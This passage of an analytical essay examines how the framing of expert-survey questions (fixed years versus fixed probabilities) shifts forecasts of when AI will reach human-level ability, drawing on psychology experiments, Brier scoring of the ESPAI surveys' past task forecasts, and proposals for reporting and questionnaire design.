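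Narrower intervals have the same problem. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, the middle 50% of a sample of four covers only about 39% of the full distribution, even if the sample is centered in the right place. Usually the sample is off-center, which lowers the coverage to 34% in the simulations. A person who reads the interval straight off the sample doesn't correct for its narrow spread or its misplaced center.

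This account also predicts that people will be less overconfident when they draw on more examples. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave several points separately, such as a low, a middle and a high value, than when they gave one interval. One plausible reason is that each question makes people search their memory for new examples. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions ask for three separate dates, including a middle one, so AI researchers answering them are probably less overconfident than people who give a single interval.

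A small memory sample can't be the whole explanation, because people are also overconfident when they only have to fill in probabilities. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments in which people divided 100% among ranges the researchers had chosen. One question was about the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker from Philadelphia. The answer is uncertain both because commutes differ from one worker to the next and because most people don't know exactly how commutes in Philadelphia are distributed.

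People's answers were about as spread out as the real distributions. They should have been more spread out, because someone who may be wrong about the typical commute should allow for that error as well as for the variation among real commutes. Soll and colleagues conclude that people knew they were unsure but didn't know how to turn that into wider forecasts.

Nearly all the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive comes from ignorance, since there are no past arrivals to consult. If people generally fail to widen their forecasts to account for their own ignorance, respondents in both halves of an ESPAI sample are probably overconfident. Flatter curves in the fixed-years half would then be an improvement, but they might still not be flat enough.

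### Accuracy and reliability

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiment that most directly compares the two formats. Participants compared uncertain quantities with a probability wheel, a disc on which the size of a colored sector represents a probability. In one version the sector stayed fixed and the answer was a value of the quantity, while in the other the value stayed fixed and the answer was a probability.

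Fixing the values did slightly but consistently better. Participants' probabilities more often rose in the correct order. Most participants preferred this version, and they were slightly faster at it. Abbas and colleagues also report that the estimated *fractiles* were more accurate and precise with this version. A fractile is the value at which a person's curve reaches a given percentage, so a 50% date is a fractile of a forecast about time.

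This supports the fixed-years framing only weakly. A "slight" difference is much smaller than a factor of two in the forecast date. Working through comparisons with a wheel is also more guided than typing three numbers into empty boxes, so it might prevent some of the mistakes people make in online surveys.

A much larger recent study favors fixed probabilities, though on a different measure. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the price of a US dollar in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. In one format, people named the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the other, they divided 100% among five ranges. Everyone answered two sets of six questions at the start of the study and again at the end, after switching formats.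 They answered three other sets in the surveys in between.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know which format better identifies good forecasters. If a format measures skill reliably, people who do well on some questions should also do well on others.

| Measure | Fixed probabilities | Fixed ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
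| Variation in accuracy that scores on other questions explain | 66% | 17% |
| Agreement among scores within a set of six questions, first survey (1 is the maximum) | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.06 to 0.50 |

Fixed-probability questions do much better on all three measures, but none of the measures shows which format gives more accurate forecasts. A correlation is unaffected by any error that everyone shares, so if a format made every forecast ten years too early, the same people would still rank best and worst. Shared error hardly matters for picking talented forecasters, but it is the main worry for a survey that averages the answers of hundreds of researchers.

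Zhu and colleagues also had to score the two formats differently, since one produces values and the other probabilities. Some of the difference in reliability comes from these scoring rules. In simulations, they found that when the outcome was close to what people expected, the scores for fixed ranges were close together, which made it hard to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones. When the outcome was surprising, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the right range could get a perfect score.

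The study agrees with Abbas and colleagues on one point. The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common with fixed probabilities. Some people gave values that fell as the percentages rose, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. People who make such mistakes haven't understood the question, and in a survey of busy researchers nobody has the chance to explain it to them.

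Reviewers in other fields have not found either format clearly better. In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues reviewed ways to collect expert judgements for decisions about medical treatments. They list the choice between fixed values and fixed probabilities among the techniques for reducing bias on which the evidence conflicts. That seems right, since the experiments measured different things. There is good reason to fix the probabilities when ranking forecasters, and some reason to fix the values when seeking coherent answers from untrained people.

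### Forecasts of when something will happen

The experiments on populations and exchange rates didn't ask about dates. The closest work on dates comes from the research group of Thomas Wallsten, a psychologist who studied how people express uncertainty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites two works for earlier differences between the framings, and Wallsten co-wrote both. One is a conference paper by Joe Tidwell, Wallsten and Don Moore on eliciting and modeling forecasts of continuous quantities. The other is a 2016 article by Wallsten, Yaron Shlomi and others on efficient ways to encode people's probability distributions. The 2016 survey team doesn't say how large the differences were or which framing gave the higher numbers.

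*Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a dissertation that Wallsten supervised with Michael Dougherty, is about forecasts of when events will happen. It tests several choices that the ESPAI team had to make in turning fixed-years answers into a curve, but it does not compare the two framings, because all of its forecasters gave probabilities for dates.

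Individual forecasts were more accurate when everyone saw the same dates than when the dates were random, but group averages were more accurate with random dates. This is probably because people tend to split probability evenly over whatever periods a question lists. When everyone sees the same list, this tendency shifts their answers in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the error. When the lists differ, the errors partly cancel. In ESPAI, every fixed-years respondent to a given question saw the same dates, so any such error would remain in the average.

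Gamma curves, which ESPAI uses, matched people's stated probabilities more closely than exponential curves did, but the exponential curves gave more accurate forecasts, apparently because the gamma curve's second adjustable number let it fit the noise in people's answers. A close fit to someone's three answers therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast. This result doesn't show that ESPAI should have used exponential curves, since Adamczewski found that the choice of curve barely changed the pooled forecast.

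The methods differed most in accuracy when an event happened long after the last date on the questionnaire. In those cases the forecast came mainly from the assumed curve, and the dissertation warns against treating it as the crowd's belief. That warning applies to the 50% dates extrapolated from the fixed-years half of ESPAI, for HLMI in 2016 and for full automation of labor.

No experiment outside AI seems to have randomly assigned people to name dates or give probabilities for the same future events and then recorded when the events happened. Such an experiment would settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues, in the most recent large comparison, fixed the date and asked about the quantity. The researchers who ran the life-expectancy surveys asked about time, but they compared average expectations and did not wait to see how long each person lived.

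### A narrower forecast and an earlier one

To apply these experiments to AI dates, imagine a researcher who answers the HLMI question as Hansson's students may have answered questions about Burma. Four possible arrival dates come to mind, and the researcher treats them as a fair picture of the future. Suppose the dates are random draws from an exponential curve with a 50% date of 30 years. If many such researchers read their 10%, 50% and 90% dates straight off their four draws, the average answers are easy to work out:

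| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The curve itself | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| Average answer from four draws | 15 years | 36 years | 77 years |

The 90% date is too early and the 10% date is too late, as one would expect from a forecast that is too narrow. Even the earliest of four dates lies, on average, at the 20% point of the curve, so these researchers have little to represent the most optimistic tenth of the possibilities. The 50% date is slightly late because a few very distant dates pull up the average.

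Researchers in the fixed-years half would count how many of their four dates fall before the date in the question, and their average answers would lie on the curve. The fixed-probabilities half would look more sceptical than the fixed-years half at 10% and 50%, and less sceptical only at 90%.

In 2023, the half of respondents asked about fixed probabilities gave earlier dates for HLMI than the other half at both 10% and 50%, the opposite of what the sampling account predicts. That account does better with the answers about truck drivers and with the 2024 survey about subjective experience in AI, as anchoring on even odds did. This similarity is unsurprising, since both explanations predict that one format gives steeper curves around much the same middle.

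There is a way to check whether the two HLMI forecasts differ in width at all. Hansson and colleagues measured the width of an interval relative to its size, by dividing the distance between its ends by its midpoint. If we do the same for the stretch between the 10% and 50% dates in 2023, the fixed-probabilities half gives

(20 − 5)/12.5 = 1.2

and the fixed-years half gives

(40 − 10)/25 = 1.2.

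The two forecasts are equally wide by this measure, but the fixed-years forecast is twice as far away. In plain years its range is also wider, at 30 years against 15. The experiments don't explain why it is later. Their participants compressed their answers towards a best guess, whereas respondents would have to compress theirs towards the present to produce the HLMI pattern.

(With medians this rounded, the exact match is partly luck, and it covers only the lower half of the forecast.)

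Most of the interval experiments couldn't have detected a shift in date. Their main measure is how often the true value falls inside an interval, and a miss counts the same whether the value is above the interval or below it. In the comparison by Hansson and colleagues, the students who judged intervals were given them ready-made. A student who thought an interval was too low and one who thought it was too high would both have given it a low probability, so their answers would have looked the same.

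AI dates also differ from the quantities in most of these experiments in ways that could create a shift. Asking when HLMI will arrive may suggest that it will arrive, which is doubtful, but asking for an interval for a country's population suggests nothing doubtful, because every country has one. People can also start from the populations they know, whereas it isn't clear which past cases should come to mind for a technology that nobody has built. Hansson and colleagues were convinced that their account would hold for any continuous quantity, including interest rates and stock prices, but both of these examples have long records of past values.

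AI Impacts has remarked that it has not seen the bias elsewhere, but according to the 2016 paper, earlier research had documented differences between the framings. Both can be true, because AI Impacts means a shift to later dates, while the established finding from research on general quantities concerns the width of forecasts. Decision analysts had been comparing such formats for decades, and *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* cites a 1992 experiment of this kind by Hora, Hora and Dodd.

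The two differences are easy to confuse in a survey about the future. A forecast that is too narrow has a 90% date that is too early, so anyone who looks only at high probabilities will see later dates in the fixed-years half and may conclude that the whole forecast is later. That conclusion would have been wrong for truck drivers in 2016 but right for HLMI, where the fixed-years dates were later at low probabilities too. Outside AI, only the Dutch life-expectancy survey comes close to showing the same shift of the whole forecast.

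## Which question has come closer to events

In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know whether either framing is more accurate. In the published version, they add that large framing effects are evidence against the forecasts in general, because if small changes in a question move the answers this much, even the average answer may be a poor guide. At most one of the two groups can be right about the 50% date for HLMI, and both may be wrong.

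Waiting for events is one way to learn which framing is more accurate. ESPAI respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, some of which it can now do. Nobody seems to have scored these forecasts by framing and published the results for any round of the survey. This could be done because Grace and colleagues have released the anonymized 2023 answers and Adamczewski has released code for fitting curves to them.

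### Giving both groups the same score

A fair test needs a probability from each group for the same date. The fixed-years group gave a few of these directly, but the fixed-probabilities group gave none, so the analysts would use each group's average fitted curve. They would choose a date, read off each group's probability for every task, and compare it with what happened.

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

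Suppose the two halves have exponential curves for some milestone, with 50% dates of 17 and 34 years, as far apart as the 2023 forecasts for HLMI. Their probabilities for the first 10 years are

1 − 2^(−10/17) = 33.5% and 1 − 2^(−10/34) = 18.4%.

| | Earlier forecast (33.5%) | Later forecast (18.4%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score if the milestone arrives within 10 years | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Score if it doesn't | 0.11 | 0.03 |

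A single milestone can't settle much, because the higher probability always wins when the event happens and the lower one always wins when it doesn't. Over many milestones, a share q of which arrive in time, a forecast of p has an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

The two forecasts tie when q is halfway between them, so the earlier forecast does better on average only if more than about 26% of such milestones arrive within 10 years. Scoring after 5 years lowers this threshold to 14%, and scoring after 20 years raises it to 45%.

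Luck matters a lot in samples of this size. Suppose the earlier forecast is exactly right and each of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey has an independent 33.5% chance of being achieved. The later forecast would still score better about one time in five.

The 2023 answers are also hard to score now because the earliest date offered to the fixed-years half of respondents was 10 years away for most questions. On those questions, they gave no probabilities for dates before 2033, and the 2026 values on their fitted curves come largely from the assumed gamma shape. The fixed-probabilities half is less affected, because many of those respondents named a date within the next few years for their 10% chance. Of the ESPAI rounds with results reported by framing, only the 2016 survey has reached its first fixed date, in mid-2026.

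### The 2016 tasks

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks with the state of AI in February 2023. Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers, since none of the fixed years had arrived. By his count, AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and the median forecasts implied about 9. The 10 included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and beating professional poker players. The 22 it had not achieved included folding laundry, winning at the video game Angry Birds and running a 5 km race faster than any human.

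The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore then checked whether earlier or later forecasts would have done better. Both did worse, scoring 0.26 with every date 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 with every date 1.5 times nearer.

The lengthened version roughly approximates the missing fixed-years half. In the 2016 regression for HLMI, the fixed-years framing multiplied the predicted time to HLMI by about 1.4. If it had the same effect for narrow tasks, Levermore's result would favor the fixed-probabilities framing.

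The advantage is very small, though. Levermore rounded most forecasts down, so a task with a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10 counted as 10% at the time of scoring. With straight lines drawn between the published dates instead, the original forecasts score 0.22 and the same forecasts stretched by a factor of 1.4 score 0.23. That difference would disappear if three of the tasks he judged met, such as answering open-ended questions, had not been met.

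Two days after publishing, Levermore revised his judgement on two tasks (playing StarCraft and explaining moves in a game), which raised the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21. In reply to a reader, he also calculated that if ChatGPT's history essays were good enough to count, the shortened forecasts would score 0.27 and the lengthened ones 0.28, reversing their order.

The 10-year date has now passed, so the two halves of the sample can be compared directly on the 15 tasks to which the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave a 50% chance within 10 years. The fixed-probabilities half scores 0.25 on each of them. The table gives the fixed-years half's scores for the seven of these tasks that also had a 90% date of 20 years, using the medians that AI Impacts published.

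| Task | Levermore's verdict in 2023 | Chance within 10 years, fixed years | Score if met | Score if not met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | Met | 65% | 0.12 | – |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a short video | Met | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| Write simple Python code from examples | Met | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | Not met | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
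| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | Not met | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | Not met | 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | Not met | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On the three tasks already met, the fixed-years half did slightly better than the fixed-probability half. The result for all seven depends on the other four, which need to be judged again because Levermore's assessment is almost four years old. If none of the four was feasible by mid-2026, the fixed-years half averages 0.17 and does better overall, but if all four were, it averages 0.35 and does worse. Roughly, it does better if at most one of the last three tasks was feasible in time, and worse otherwise.

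Even a new assessment would be provisional, because respondents forecast when a leading lab could manage each task with less than a year's work. If a robot wins the 5 km race in the spring of 2027, the task may already have been feasible in mid-2026. Levermore allowed for this by giving each forecast an extra year.

### Two mathematics tasks

The clearest recent outcomes are in mathematics. In 2023, six of the 39 tasks were more than 10 years away in the pooled forecast. The two most distant were proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22 years) and solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" (27 years).

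The survey's example of such an unsolved problem is a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI, including two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force on the fluid, and the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

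The task was therefore met. Its wording doesn't require a prize, so the score doesn't depend on when the Clay Institute pays out or for which version. If anything, the September date is late. The survey asks about feasibility, so a lab that solved the problem in September 2026 could count as having been able to do it up to a year earlier, which would be two years into a 27-year forecast.

The published task forecasts combine the two framings, so it is harder to say which one this result favors. If the curves are exponential and the halves differ by the same factor of two as for HLMI, a pooled date of 27 years corresponds to roughly 19 years in the fixed-probabilities half and 39 in the fixed-years half. The chances within three years are then about 10% and 5%, which give Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.90. The fixed-probabilities half does better, but both scores are very poor, and the choice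 of question accounts for only a small part of the error.

Researchers did not expect the result soon, even shortly before it happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the December 2024 survey's median estimate for this task was about 2054. The pooled date in the 2023 survey was 2050, so the forecast seems to have moved later in the last two years before the event.

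A different panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This fixed-year question produced an earlier forecast than ESPAI's two framings combined. The event was easier, since substantial help was enough, and different experts answered at a later date. Still, a fixed-year question evidently doesn't guarantee a late forecast.

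The theorem task is less clear-cut. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced AI solutions to a large collection of open problems, and *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, gathered mathematicians' responses. Roman Sauer, for example, recognized a technique from his own papers in the solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions deeply creative. Journals would surely publish results like these. However, Levermore labels the 2016 version of the task as proving *and generating* top theorems, and OpenAI's models were answering questions that mathematicians had already asked. A strict judge could count the task as unmet until an AI system also regularly chooses its own theorems.

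A record of the forecasts and their wording at least limits how far people can reinterpret them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each new AI achievement by saying nobody denied it would happen, when they had denied it themselves.

### Fast progress and earlier dates

The mathematics results fit a wider pattern. Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

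Most of these forecasts predict a test score or a revenue figure for a set date, so they don't compare the two framings. They may still seem to favor the fixed-probability question, because it usually gives earlier dates and events have come earlier than forecast.

That is a reasonable argument for a reader who only wants a good forecast, but it doesn't show that the question is better at finding out what researchers believe. Suppose everyone in both halves privately expects a milestone in 25 years, but one question leads people to say 17 and the other leads them to say 34. The answer of 17 will look better if the milestone arrives after 5 years, and 34 will look better if it takes 40. In either case, the answer that looks better still misstates what the researchers believed.

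The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 illustrates the problem, because its fixed-years half often gave the earlier forecasts. For writing simple Python code, that half's median was a 70% chance within 10 years, against 50% in the fixed-probabilities half. Levermore judged a very similar task met by 2023, so the fixed-years half scores 0.09 and the other half 0.25. Fast progress thus favors whichever half was more optimistic, which is the fixed-years half when the list of dates is 1, 5 and 10 years, and usually the fixed-probabilities half when the list runs to 40 or 50.

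The number of successes also exaggerates how much evidence there is. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. That one misjudgement made several of them too slow. Milestones in the same field tend to arrive early or late together. If n outcomes all have a correlation of r with each other, they tell us as much about the average as

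n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 39 tasks and a correlation of only 0.2, that is between four and five. The hundreds of mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026 are probably closer to one surprise than to hundreds.

Milestones that AI has missed need to count too, because scoring only the achievements that made the news always favors the higher probability and gives a perfect score to a forecaster who always says 100%. In 2023, Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A scoring based on robotics might favor the fixed-years half, even though the same people had answered the same questions.

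Comparing how well each half put the tasks in order reduces the influence of overall speed, because the order stays the same if a question makes every date twice as far away. Levermore found that the order of the 2016 forecasts contained information, since shuffling them among the tasks worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.31. The order was much less useful for mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem.

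Comparing the two halves this way would require the individual answers, because 15 of the 32 tasks are tied in the 2016 fixed-probabilities medians, each with a 50% date of 10 years.

Scoring the HLMI forecasts will take much longer. The only fixed date to have passed is the 2016 survey's 10-year date. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 1% chance of HLMI by then, and the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave less than 10%. Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the fixed-years half has the better score, but by less than 0.01.

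The equivalent date for the 2023 survey is October 2033. The median chance of HLMI by then was 10% in the fixed-years half and about 23%, by interpolation, in the fixed-probabilities half. If HLMI exists by that date, their scores will be 0.81 and 0.59 respectively. If it doesn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.05. Either outcome will be a single event, and the last fixed year, 2063, will still be three decades away.

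## How surveys should ask and report

In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The pooled date from the 2016 ESPAI was 2061. Most of this 21-year difference comes from how the surveys were run, rather than from experts becoming more sceptical in the roughly three years between them.

### Comparing like with like

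Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so their results should be compared with 2057, the 2016 figure that AI Impacts gives for that framing alone. The samples also differed. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which attract people who expect to build it. Another 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and their median was 2050. ESPAI's stricter definition could explain the seven-year gap between 2050 and 2057, as could chance in a group of 29.

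Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the ESPAI team calls these results very close to its own date of 2057.

The team picked the right framing, but the match is looser than it looks. Walsh's respondents chose from a menu of 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so nobody could answer 2061 or 2065. He got both figures by interpolating between 2050 and 2075, and the answers themselves show only that the median fell somewhere in those 25 years. He also used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, so similar dates would make his respondents the more sceptical group. (ESPAI's pooled date would have matched Walsh's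 AI researchers exactly, by coincidence.)

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also fixed the probabilities when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that within 50 years AI could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The 2016 paper's regression had tested the framing gap, but the three researchers doubted that the gap was real, saying the 2016 team had offered no statistical analysis of it. Later surveys have made the gap much harder to doubt.

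The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large survey, from April and May 2026, which split the question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then named the years by which this agreement would have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening, *assuming it happens before 2100*. The median expert gave 2039, 2050 and 2065.

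So 2050 is not a 50% date in the sense used for other surveys. The overall chance by any year is

chance that it happens before 2100 × chance by that year if it does,

which is 80% × 50% = 40% for 2050. To reach 50% overall, the second factor has to be 62.5%, halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065. That puts the ordinary 50% date at about 2057. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from two questions.)

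The closest match to the institute's survey is the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 ESPAI, whose median was 2043. If those researchers ignored the possibility that HLMI never arrives, the institute's comparable date is 2050, seven years later. If they allowed for it, the comparable date is 2057, 14 years later. Comparing 2050 with ESPAI's pooled date of 2047 gives a delay of only three years. None of these gaps cleanly measures a change of opinion, because the institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers and its definition is easier to meet.

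| Survey | Event | What the question fixed | Median date for a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016, one half | Every task, better and more cheaply | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2057 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 10%, 50%, 90%, with a menu of years | 2061 and 2065 |
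| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2068 |
| ESPAI 2023, one half | Every task, better and more cheaply | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Non-physical work | 25%, 50%, 75%, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't always use the same framing, so readers have to check each question. For the Millennium Prize problems, it fixed the year at 2040 and asked for a probability. In the survey behind *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it asked in which year there would first be three companies worth $10 billion with at most five full-time employees each. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

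### One number or two

The ESPAI team averages the framings for want of a reason to prefer either, but there is a stronger argument for doing so. If two forecasts give probabilities p₁ and p₂, the Brier score of their average is always better than the average of their two scores, by exactly

((p₁ − p₂)/2)².

In 2023, for example, the two framings gave medians of 50% and 30% for HLMI within 20 years, which average to 40%. If HLMI exists by then, the 40% forecast has a squared error of 0.36, while the separate forecasts have errors of 0.25 and 0.49, a mean of 0.37. If it doesn't, the 40% forecast has an error of 0.16, against a mean of 0.17. Averaging therefore has a lower expected error than picking a framing at random in either case, so someone who can't tell which framing is better should average the two.

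The guarantee is small, though, and the average can still be less accurate than the better of the two framings. For the 50% dates of 17 and 34 years, the pooled date of 24 years will be closest only if HLMI arrives between 20.5 and 29 years after the survey, or roughly from 2044 to 2052. The fixed-probabilities date will be closest if HLMI arrives earlier, and the fixed-years date will be closest if it arrives later.

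Averaging cancels errors only when they are in opposite directions, and recent forecasts have often been wrong in the same direction. The pooled ESPAI forecast for solving a Millennium Prize problem was so late that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities halves were almost certainly both too late. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for scores at fixed dates on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks are a partial counterexample, since Levermore found the fixed-probabilities half about right overall. If the fixed-years half was too late, averaging the two made the forecast worse.

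Giving the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers equal weight is no safer for finding out what researchers believe. If only the fixed-probabilities question misleads people, the pooled date keeps part of the error. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect both framings. Asking about occupations instead of tasks gives a date decades later in both, so the average can't show which wording is closer to what people think.

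Adamczewski accepts this last point and pools more, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight to get a 50% date of 2073. He thinks that results for each framing should also be available, but that pooling is necessary for a useful result. He also notes that the ESPAI papers are inconsistent, because their headline results keep HLMI and FAOL apart but merge the two framings, while an objection to pooling in principle would apply to both kinds of pooling.

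His practical argument is that readers will settle on one number anyway. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If surveyors published 17 and 34 years without a pooled figure, many writers would presumably quote whichever suited them. Seven articles are not many, but the worry is reasonable. A pooled figure on its own also misleads people, though, because a reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that half the sample gave a much earlier date and the other half a much later one.

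Adamczewski is more confident in his advice on presentation. He urges people to report two points on the curve instead of only the survey's 50% date. His short version is that surveyed experts think full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Where there is room, he would add that a quarter of experts put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. This spread of answers would replace the confidence band in the ESPAI papers, which casual readers can mistake for the range of opinion.

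Showing the spread of answers is an improvement. Adamczewski concedes that some of the width comes from differences in wording, but most of it is probably real disagreement. Even among respondents who were all asked the fixed-years question, the middle 70% of answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%.

The 80% point is harder to defend. It lies 80 years after the survey, far beyond the last date in the fixed-years questions, so it is an extrapolation for most respondents who were asked those questions. Reporting two dates that were on the questionnaire would be safer.

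Adamczewski attributes the opposing view to "purists", who hold that answers this sensitive to wording show an unstable opinion at best, or none at all. On this view, surveyors should report the results for each framing separately, without combining them. Grace and colleagues partly take this view when they treat framing effects as evidence against the forecasts.

That view fits the level of the forecasts better than their movement. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI came 12 years closer in both framings. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues found that the change was also significant within the fixed-probabilities half alone (p = 0.0052). If the forecasts were only a product of the wording, they should not have changed while the wording stayed the same. So it is reasonable to report the change in opinion as a single figure and current opinion as a range.

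A report can state the 2023 range for HLMI in one sentence, without fitting curves: the median researcher gave a 30% chance by 2043 when asked for a probability, and named 2043 for a 50% chance when asked for a year. A pooled curve can go next to it for anyone who needs a single distribution for a calculation. Someone planning for HLMI should still check whether the plan works for both 17 and 34 years, because the pooled date doesn't show that.

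Wording matters in the write-up too. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it presented a question that asked for a *metaprediction*, a forecast of how other people will judge something. The institute revised the post and its report, and one critic thanked it for the change. Authors who fixed the years could likewise report the answer as given, such as "a 30% chance by 2043", instead of converting it into a date that nobody gave.

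### Changes to the questionnaire

Changing the questions may take more of respondents' time, unlike better reporting. The 2016 ESPAI took 12 minutes, and the team kept it short so that people without strong views would also finish it. AI Impacts says the later version takes about 15 minutes, with payments of around $50 per person. Adding questions could discourage some of the respondents whom the payments were meant to attract.

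The easiest rule to follow is to keep every framing that earlier rounds used. Keeping both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions adds no time for respondents if each person answers only one kind, as in ESPAI. But each trend then comes from half the sample, which makes its margin of error about 1.4 times as large. A small new survey may have enough respondents for only one framing. Fixed-probability questions would be the better choice if the aim is to compare results with earlier surveys, because their record goes back furthest.

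The main weakness of fixed-probability questions is that asking *when* suggests that the event will happen. Müller and Bostrom offered a box marked "never", and 16.5% of their respondents ticked it for the 90% chance. In the 2023 ESPAI, which had only an open box, hardly anyone seems to have written "never" for HLMI. However, the surveys had different respondents, and people do sometimes express doubt in an open box. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 of 164 people wrote more than 5,000 years for at least one scenario, and the team read those answers as "never".

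A visible "never" box probably helps and takes no extra time, but the results also have to include the people who tick it. Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages, which makes the published 90% date of 2075 too early as a summary of the whole group. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking separately whether AGI will arrive before 2100, which requires one more answer. In ESPAI, that question should come after the usual one so that it can't affect the answers used to track the trend.

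Varying the dates also adds no work for respondents, and both the 2019 survey and the dissertation on event forecasts suggest that the choice of dates matters. ESPAI could keep 10, 20 and 40 years for half of its fixed-years respondents and give the rest randomly chosen dates. With a sample like the one in 2023, the margin of error for comparing the framings at the old dates would grow only from about 5 percentage points to 6. Including dates two or three years away would also let researchers score the forecasts sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked four questions of this kind, about milestones such as self-driving cars, to test their respondents' forecasting skill.

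Surveys could vary the probabilities in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute has used 25% and 75% where ESPAI uses 10% and 90%, but always with different events or different respondents, so nobody can tell from these surveys how the change affects the 50% date.

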